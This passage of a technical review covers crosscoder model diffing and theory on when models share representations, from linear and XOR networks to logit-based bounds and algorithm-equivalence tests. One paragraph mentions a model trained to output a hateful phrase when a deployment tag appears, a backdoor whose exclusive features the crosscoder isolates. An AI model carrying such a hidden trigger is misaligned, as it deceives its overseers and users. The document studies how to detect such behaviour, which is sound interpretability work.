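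### Why exclusive features can go missing

Crosscoders also have the opposite bias, toward shared features. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and a shared feature reduces the error in two models at once. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Training favors the shared feature because it reduces the total loss by 1.2 rather than 1.0, although the exclusive feature matters more in the model that has it.

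*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that this competition also affects which exclusive features are learned. In Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. An exclusive feature has to explain more than a shared one to be learned, so training may combine several concepts in one feature. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data. When a dictionary of 4,096 features had ample room for 450 true concepts, its exclusive features were no more active than the shared ones. With 1,024 features for 700 concepts, the exclusive features became more active.

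They reduced the competition by requiring about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to have the same decoder direction in both models. The penalty on these features was only 10–20% of the usual one, so they could represent much of what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when its input contained a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

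Oddly, the crosscoders found nearly the same number of exclusive features for the base and fine-tuned models, and similar kinds of features in both. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change when a feature is active, which would make the old and new versions look like two exclusive features. The number of exclusive features therefore doesn't reliably measure how many concepts a model has gained or lost.

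Minder and colleagues removed the bias towards shared features by using a version of BatchTopK that selects the active features separately for each model. This version labelled more features as exclusive, but it also produced more duplicates, and the number of features that passed both checks did not increase.

### Reserving features for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some features for the differences between two models. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training. Features in the first part can read from and write to only model A, those in the second only model B, and those in the third both models. The features exclusive to one model therefore can't lower the training loss by helping to reconstruct the other model's activations.

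On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also usually mislabelled more of the shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

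They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, two separately trained models that split text into tokens differently. They reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for the individual models. One of Qwen's features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda, and reversing it made answers about Tiananmen Square more truthful. One of Llama's features promoted the idea that the United States is superior to other countries. In another comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

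The exclusive label is much weaker evidence here than in a standard crosscoder, because the researchers decide in advance how many features will have it. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of these features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The random seed also affects which features appear. In three runs with the same settings, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the more specific Chinese ones appeared in only two.

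### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used a crosscoder to compare a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary (dense) model. They trained both from scratch on the same scientific papers, code and stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. They found 910 features exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. They conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features.

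The evidence for this is limited. The ratios did not form three separate groups, so the counts depend on the chosen cut-offs. Chaudhari and colleagues used Minder and colleagues' formula but set the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7. A feature could therefore count as exclusive when its shorter decoder direction was up to 60% as long as the other, compared with 20% under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs. A crosscoder trained on two dense models with different seeds would show how many exclusive features to expect without a difference in architecture.

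They also treat decoder cosines near zero as a sign that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. But we should expect a cosine near zero even for a perfectly shared feature, because the models were trained independently. Using the remedy of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues is risky for the same reason. It forces some features to have the same decoder direction in both models, which assumes that the models have common coordinates. This assumption may explain why the penalty settings that worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions for these models, though Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to greater differences between the models' activations. A version for independent models could require a feature's two decoder vectors to have the same length but let them point in different directions.

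### Testing a feature labelled exclusive

A label of "exclusive" is a prediction that an intervention will work in one model and have no equivalent in the other. We can test it in five steps:

1. Add the feature's decoder direction to the activations of the model that has it, and check that the behaviour changes more than it does with a random direction of the same length.
2. Look for an equivalent direction in the other model without using the crosscoder. We can send the direction through a fitted map, or subtract the other model's average activation on text where the feature is inactive from its average on text where the feature is active.
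3. Steer the other model with this direction at several strengths, and compare the effects.
4. Do the same with features labelled as shared.
5. Train the crosscoder again from another seed and check whether the feature reappears.

The fourth step is essential because an inaccurate map may cause a transfer to fail. Earlier experiments showed that steering vectors transfer unevenly even between models of the same family. If many shared features also fail to transfer, a failure is only weak evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model.

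Jiralerspong and Bricken carried out much of this test. They fitted an affine map between Llama and Qwen, steered both models with each feature, and had a language model rate how similar the results were. The political features got the highest possible score for exclusivity. In a separate test on 30 prompts, strengthening the American feature steadily changed Llama's answers but did not change Qwen's rating. They also tested whether the shared features could be used to transfer a direction from one model to the other. They took a vector that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared features closest to it in Llama, and averaged the same features' directions in Qwen. The resulting vector made Qwen flatter the user too.

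A fine-tuned model largely shares its base model's coordinates, so we can test features without a map between the two. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest ratios closed 50% of the gap near the start of the answer, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the features with the lowest ratios closed slightly more of the gap than those with the highest. Ranking the L1 crosscoder's features by latent scaling instead identified the ones that closed more of the gap.

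Over full answers, even using all the crosscoder's features closed only 59% of the gap between the models. The part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of it on its own. So a concept's absence from the list of exclusive features is weak evidence that fine-tuning did not change it.

A feature that passes these tests is exclusive to one model as a representation, but the other model may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may encode the concept of alignment with the Communist Party even if it has no single direction that works like Qwen's. Passing also doesn't show that fine-tuning created the feature because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text.

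## Does the same function require the same representation?

Two models that give the same answers can represent their inputs in different coordinates, and sometimes no rotation or other linear map makes the representations match. Models with similar representations can also behave differently. Both can happen even in very simple networks, yet many researchers infer similar representations from similar behaviour, and others make the converse inference. For large language models, whether these inferences hold depends largely on how much spare capacity the models have and how closely their predictions agree.

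### Linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied linear networks that compute W₂W₁x, where the hidden activation is h = W₁x. As with the value and output matrices of an attention head, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q. This changes h to Qh but leaves every output the same. Unless Q is a rotation or a uniform rescaling, it also changes the geometry of the hidden activations.

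For example, suppose a network returns its two inputs unchanged. In one version, both weight matrices are the identity. In another, W₁ = diag(1, 3) and W₂ = diag(1, 1/3). If the inputs are the four corners of a square, the hidden activations of the second version form the 1-by-3 rectangle from the earlier example. The CKA between the two hidden layers is therefore 0.78, although both versions compute the same function.

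A hidden layer can also encode inputs that have no effect on the answer, as long as W₂ cancels them. This extra freedom makes almost any geometry possible. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task perfectly and arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

The converse inference fails because we can keep W₁ and change W₂. The hidden representation then stays exactly the same while the function changes.

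Braun and colleagues also tested a method common in neuroscience, using linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on how much each network encoded, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. Even when they did, a network that encoded only the relevant inputs poorly predicted the activations of one that also encoded irrelevant inputs.

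They then asked which further requirements would force the networks to share a geometry:

| Requirement, besides solving the task | Fixes the geometry up to rotation? |
|---|---|
| Low error on new data | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the inputs | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | Yes |

Noise in the inputs passes through the product W₂W₁, so its effect depends only on the function. Noise in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, while noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

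|H|² + |W₂|²

where H is the table of hidden activations. In the example, scaled so that each column of inputs has length 1, this sum is 4 for the identity version and 11.1 for the stretched one. The identity version has the lowest possible value. In general, the last two requirements in the table select different geometries, unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### Spare neurons in nonlinear networks

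Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the argument to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They considered a broad class of symmetries, which preserve the output for every possible input, and proved that these act on the hidden activations in only three ways:

- **Adding features.** A new neuron has no effect if its output weight is zero, and neither does a group of new neurons whose outputs cancel.
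- **Duplicating features.** We can copy a neuron and split its output weight between the copies.
- **Scaling features.** In a relu network, we can rescale a neuron's input and output weights, as in the toy network.

Adding, duplicating or scaling a neuron can change the similarity matrix, the table of dot products between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Each neuron adds the product of its activations for the two inputs to their dot product, so a new neuron adds a term, a duplicate doubles an existing term, and scaling a neuron by c multiplies its term by c². The calculation does not include a neuron's effect on the output.

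Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with the XOR task, which is to decide whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, have different signs. They trained 1,000 relu networks with two hidden neurons, and 296 reached almost zero loss. Nearly all of these solutions belonged to two families, one that uses only the difference between the inputs and one that uses only their sum. Rescaled to whole numbers, one network from each family computes:

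- **Difference network:** 2·relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1
- **Sum network:** relu(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂) − 1

Both return 1 if the signs differ and −1 if they are the same. Their hidden activations have these dot products:

| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Sum network | Difference network with a spare neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
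| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 800 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 808 |

The correlation between the difference network and the sum network is −0.03. We could object that their functions are not the same, because they agree only on the four inputs of the task. For example, given the input (0, 0), the difference network returns −1 and the sum network returns 1.

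The last column avoids this objection. It describes the difference network with one more hidden neuron, relu(10x₁ + 10x₂ + 20). The neuron's output weight is zero, so the network's output is unchanged for every input, but the correlation with the original difference network is only −0.02. The correlation with the sum network, which computes a different function, is above 0.999.

Wider networks have more of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues prove that for some sets of test inputs, a wide enough network can match almost any similarity matrix, or its opposite, without changing its function. The inputs must be affinely independent, so there can be at most one more input than there are input coordinates. The proof guarantees this result for P inputs when the network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare neurons, which is 4,949 for 100 inputs and 499,499 for 1,000. At realistic widths, the guarantee therefore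 covers only small test sets, although a few spare neurons can still distort the scores on larger ones.

Choosing the smallest weights removes the freedom. Suppose a relu neuron has input weights of length p and output weights of length q. Rescaling the neuron leaves the product β = pq unchanged, and p² + q² is smallest when p and q are both √β. The neuron's activations are then proportional to √β, so its term in the similarity matrix is proportional to β. Three things follow:

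- A neuron with more influence on the output has more weight in the similarity matrix.
- A neuron with no influence has β = 0 and disappears from the matrix.
- Two copies of a neuron, with β/2 each, contribute as much as the original.

Under conditions that the XOR solutions satisfy, all minimum-norm networks with the same function and the same catalogue of symmetries have the same similarity matrix, regardless of width. This selects one geometry for each function, so the difference network and the sum network can still have different geometries.

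### When equal predictions fix the last layer

The results in favour of shared representations are strongest for a language model's final layer. There, the score of a word y is f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the final activation for the text x and g(y) is the word's unembedding vector. In 2021, Roeder and others proved that if two such models always give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns the final activations of one into those of the other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review this result. The argument is short:

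1. Compare each word y with a fixed reference word y₀. The softmax's normalising constant cancels, which leaves log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. If a second model, with activations f′ and unembedding vectors g′, gives the same probabilities, its dot products must be the same for every x and y.
3. Choose as many words as f(x) has entries, so that the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Make these vectors the columns of a matrix L, and do the same with the second model's vectors to get L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
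4. L is invertible, so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. The matrix A is the same for every input.

Step 3 needs more tokens than coordinates. This is easy to satisfy, since GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates. The activations must also span the whole space, or A might not be invertible. The models need the same vocabulary and the same final width, but their earlier layers can have entirely different architectures. *All or None* (2024) relaxes the conditions on width and span by allowing a broader class of maps.

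The linear map A between the two final layers preserves everything a linear probe can read, but not necessarily cosines or distances, so CCA between the layers would be 1, while CKA could be much lower. If the models end with RMSNorm and we fold its gains into the unembedding, all final activations have the same length, so A must preserve the length of every activation. When the activations are varied enough, only a rotation does this, and CKA is then also 1.

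These results do not apply to intermediate layers, for which Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem. The theorem is also only about agreement between models, and does not show that either model represents the real causes behind its data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes results about agreement from structural results, such as proofs that a representation disentangles the factors that produced the data.

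### When predictions are only close

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. KL divergence, which cross-entropy training also reduces, is the usual measure of how far apart they are. But it weights each difference by the word's probability, so differences on unlikely words barely affect it.

Suppose two classifiers both give "cat" a probability above 0.999 for a picture of a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "truck" 10⁻⁸, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.0009, but the log-probabilities of "dog" and "truck" each differ by 9.2 between the models. Step 1 of the proof shows that the geometry depends on log-probabilities.

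Nielsen and colleagues use this to prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map relates their final activations. In their construction, each label has a cluster of activations, and the second model arranges the clusters in a different order. They then lengthen the unembedding vectors, which makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation never exceeded 0.001.

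They found similar rearrangements in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two coordinates in the final layer. In one classifier, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The experiment therefore shows that nearly equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Two coordinates also leave little room for ten classes. On a simple artificial task, wider networks had more similar final layers.

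A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the logit distance d, the root-mean-square length of the difference between two models' logit vectors, after centring each vector. They prove that

mean CCA correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where m is the number of coordinates in the final layer and μ is the mth-largest eigenvalue of the logits' covariance matrix. A small KL divergence also limits d², but only up to a factor of 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives to any word. With 50,000 words, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would then guarantee only that d² is below about 2,300.

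The difference matters when one model learns to copy another. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise 33 classes of birds, along with attributes such as the colour of the crest. They then trained students to match either the teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence, or its logits:

| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Mean CCA correlation with the teacher |
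|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student matching probabilities | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would succeed about 3% of the time. The student that matched probabilities did the main task at least as well as its teacher, but had lost almost all the linear information about attributes. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with language models.

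### Hard tasks and matching neurons

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue for similarity in the hidden layers. They formalise Cao and Yamins's informal proposal that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike.

They compare networks by their pre-activations, the neurons' values before ReLU. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's pre-activations into the other's without losing information. The networks are strongly aligned if each neuron in one corresponds to a single neuron in the other, apart from scale.

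The main theorem is that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment of all the used neurons in the earlier layer. A relu neuron is used if its pre-activation is positive on some of the task's inputs and negative on others, and its weights into the next layer are nonzero. The theorem holds because relu has a kink at zero, which a linear map cannot move or remove.

For example, suppose network A has pre-activations z₁ and z₂, and network B has pre-activations z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The networks are weakly aligned at this layer. If the next layer in each network takes input from both neurons, its response changes slope along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 in A, but along z₁ = −z₂ and z₁ = z₂ in B. A linear map between the next layers' responses cannot move these lines, so the networks cannot also be weakly aligned at the next layer.

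The theorem also gives a lower bound on the share of neurons that match:

share of matched neurons ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, and m is the fewest used neurons with which any network of this architecture can reach the same loss. If a task needs at least 600 used neurons in a layer of 1,000, then 60% of the neurons are guaranteed to match. If 50 used neurons are enough, only 5% are guaranteed to match.

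The XOR networks do not contradict the theorem because they do not meet its assumption of weak alignment. No linear map turns x₂ − x₁ into x₁ + x₂, so the hidden layers of the difference network and the sum network are not weakly aligned. The theorem therefore applies only to networks whose hidden layers are already quite similar.

In a further result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, that similarity follows from the output. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and have no redundant units, the alignment passes backwards through the network, layer by layer. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so weights picked at random would almost surely avoid them. Training doesn't pick weights at random, though. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour the exceptions, but leave the question open.

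Approximate alignment is harder to pass backwards through the layers, because the bound on the error is multiplied by a factor L at each one. If L were 2 at each of ten layers, the bound on the squared error would be multiplied by 2²⁰, or about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for any real network.

### Which assumptions fit language models

The results for and against shared representations are compatible. The spare neuron in the XOR example has an output weight of zero, so it is not a used neuron. Yamins and Nayebi also accept that strongly aligned networks can have different similarity matrices, because one may contain more copies of a neuron than the other. They propose removing the redundant part before computing RSA or CKA.

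The disagreement is about how much spare capacity real models have. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m/d is moderate or high in language models, because larger models keep reaching lower losses. Lower losses show that extra neurons help, but m counts only the neurons that every solution needs. Theiss and colleagues object that if models grow along with their tasks, harder tasks don't necessarily leave fewer solutions. Measuring m/d would settle much of this, and Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating it by pruning neurons or retraining narrower models.

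Yamins and Nayebi find that, in transformers, the theorem applies to MLP neurons and attention heads but not to the coordinates of the residual stream. If language models met all the conditions and m/d were high, most MLP neurons should recur across seeds. But the earlier comparison of five language models classified only 1–5% of neurons as universal, so at least one condition probably fails. The models may be too loosely aligned, or their neurons may have too much freedom. The main theorems cover ReLU and softplus, a smooth relative, but not GELU, which GPT-2 uses, although Yamins and Nayebi expect the argument to carry over.

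The minimum-norm assumption is also only partly realistic. Weight decay, which is common in training, penalises large weights and so pushes models towards small-norm solutions. But the outlier coordinates described earlier take very large values, which later layers multiply by tiny gains. These coordinates can dominate a similarity matrix much as the spare XOR neuron does, although unlike that neuron they affect the output, through normalisation.

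Only copies of one model make exactly equal predictions. When separately trained language models have a similar loss, that guarantees little about whether their representations are similar, because these models give most words tiny probabilities. Yet rotations fitted between model families transferred the effects of words well, so something other than the function must make the representations alike. Nielsen and colleagues suggest the cause is the early dynamics of training, and Braun and colleagues suggest it is a preference for solutions that tolerate noise in the weights. Under either explanation, we would still have to compare the activations to learn whether models that behave similarly have similar representations.

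### One algorithm or several

Models with similar representations can still process them in different ways. The best-known dispute concerns modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a third. In 2023, Nanda and others found that a small transformer had placed the numbers around circles and added their angles, using the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

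Later that year, Zhong and others named this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead. On a clock face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling that angle gives the answer, 8. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre, which has no direction, so for such pairs the network needs other circles, which have the numbers in a different order. Small changes to the architecture or training settings determined which algorithm a network learned, and some networks combined several.

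In 2025, McCracken and others argued that these solutions are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Clock and Pizza networks both represent numbers as points on circles but combine the points differently, so whether they learn "the same algorithm" depends partly on the level of description.

Sun and Toneva make the level of description part of their definition, because they find that leaving it out has absurd consequences. In their framework, two explanations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. This leads to a test of whether two models share a mechanism, without first writing the mechanism down:

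1. For each model, find the components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. Changing these components produces variants that should use the same mechanism.
2. Take one model, one of its variants and the other model. Check whether the first model's representation is closer to that of its variant or to that of the other model, allowing for linear maps.
3. Repeat this many times, with the two models exchanging roles. Let s be the share of comparisons in which the variant was closer.
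4. Calculate the score 1 − |2s − 1|.

If the models share a mechanism, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0.8 if the variant is closer 60% of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer. Using many variants also reduces the problem of spare neurons, because a difference between models no longer counts if it is just as large between two variants of one model.

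The best evidence for the test comes from hand-written transformers whose mechanisms Sun and Toneva already knew. In a more speculative experiment, they compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks, but not for articles or prepositions. Sun and Toneva had expected this, because they regard the placement of final punctuation and closing brackets as mainly a matter of grammar. Nobody knows the true mechanisms for these two tasks, so the result cannot confirm that the score is right.

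The test also still requires mechanistic analysis. Step 1 depends on knowing which components matter, and for GPT-2 and Pythia that knowledge came from earlier studies of their circuits. If those studies missed a component, changing it could produce a variant with a different mechanism, and the score would be unreliable.
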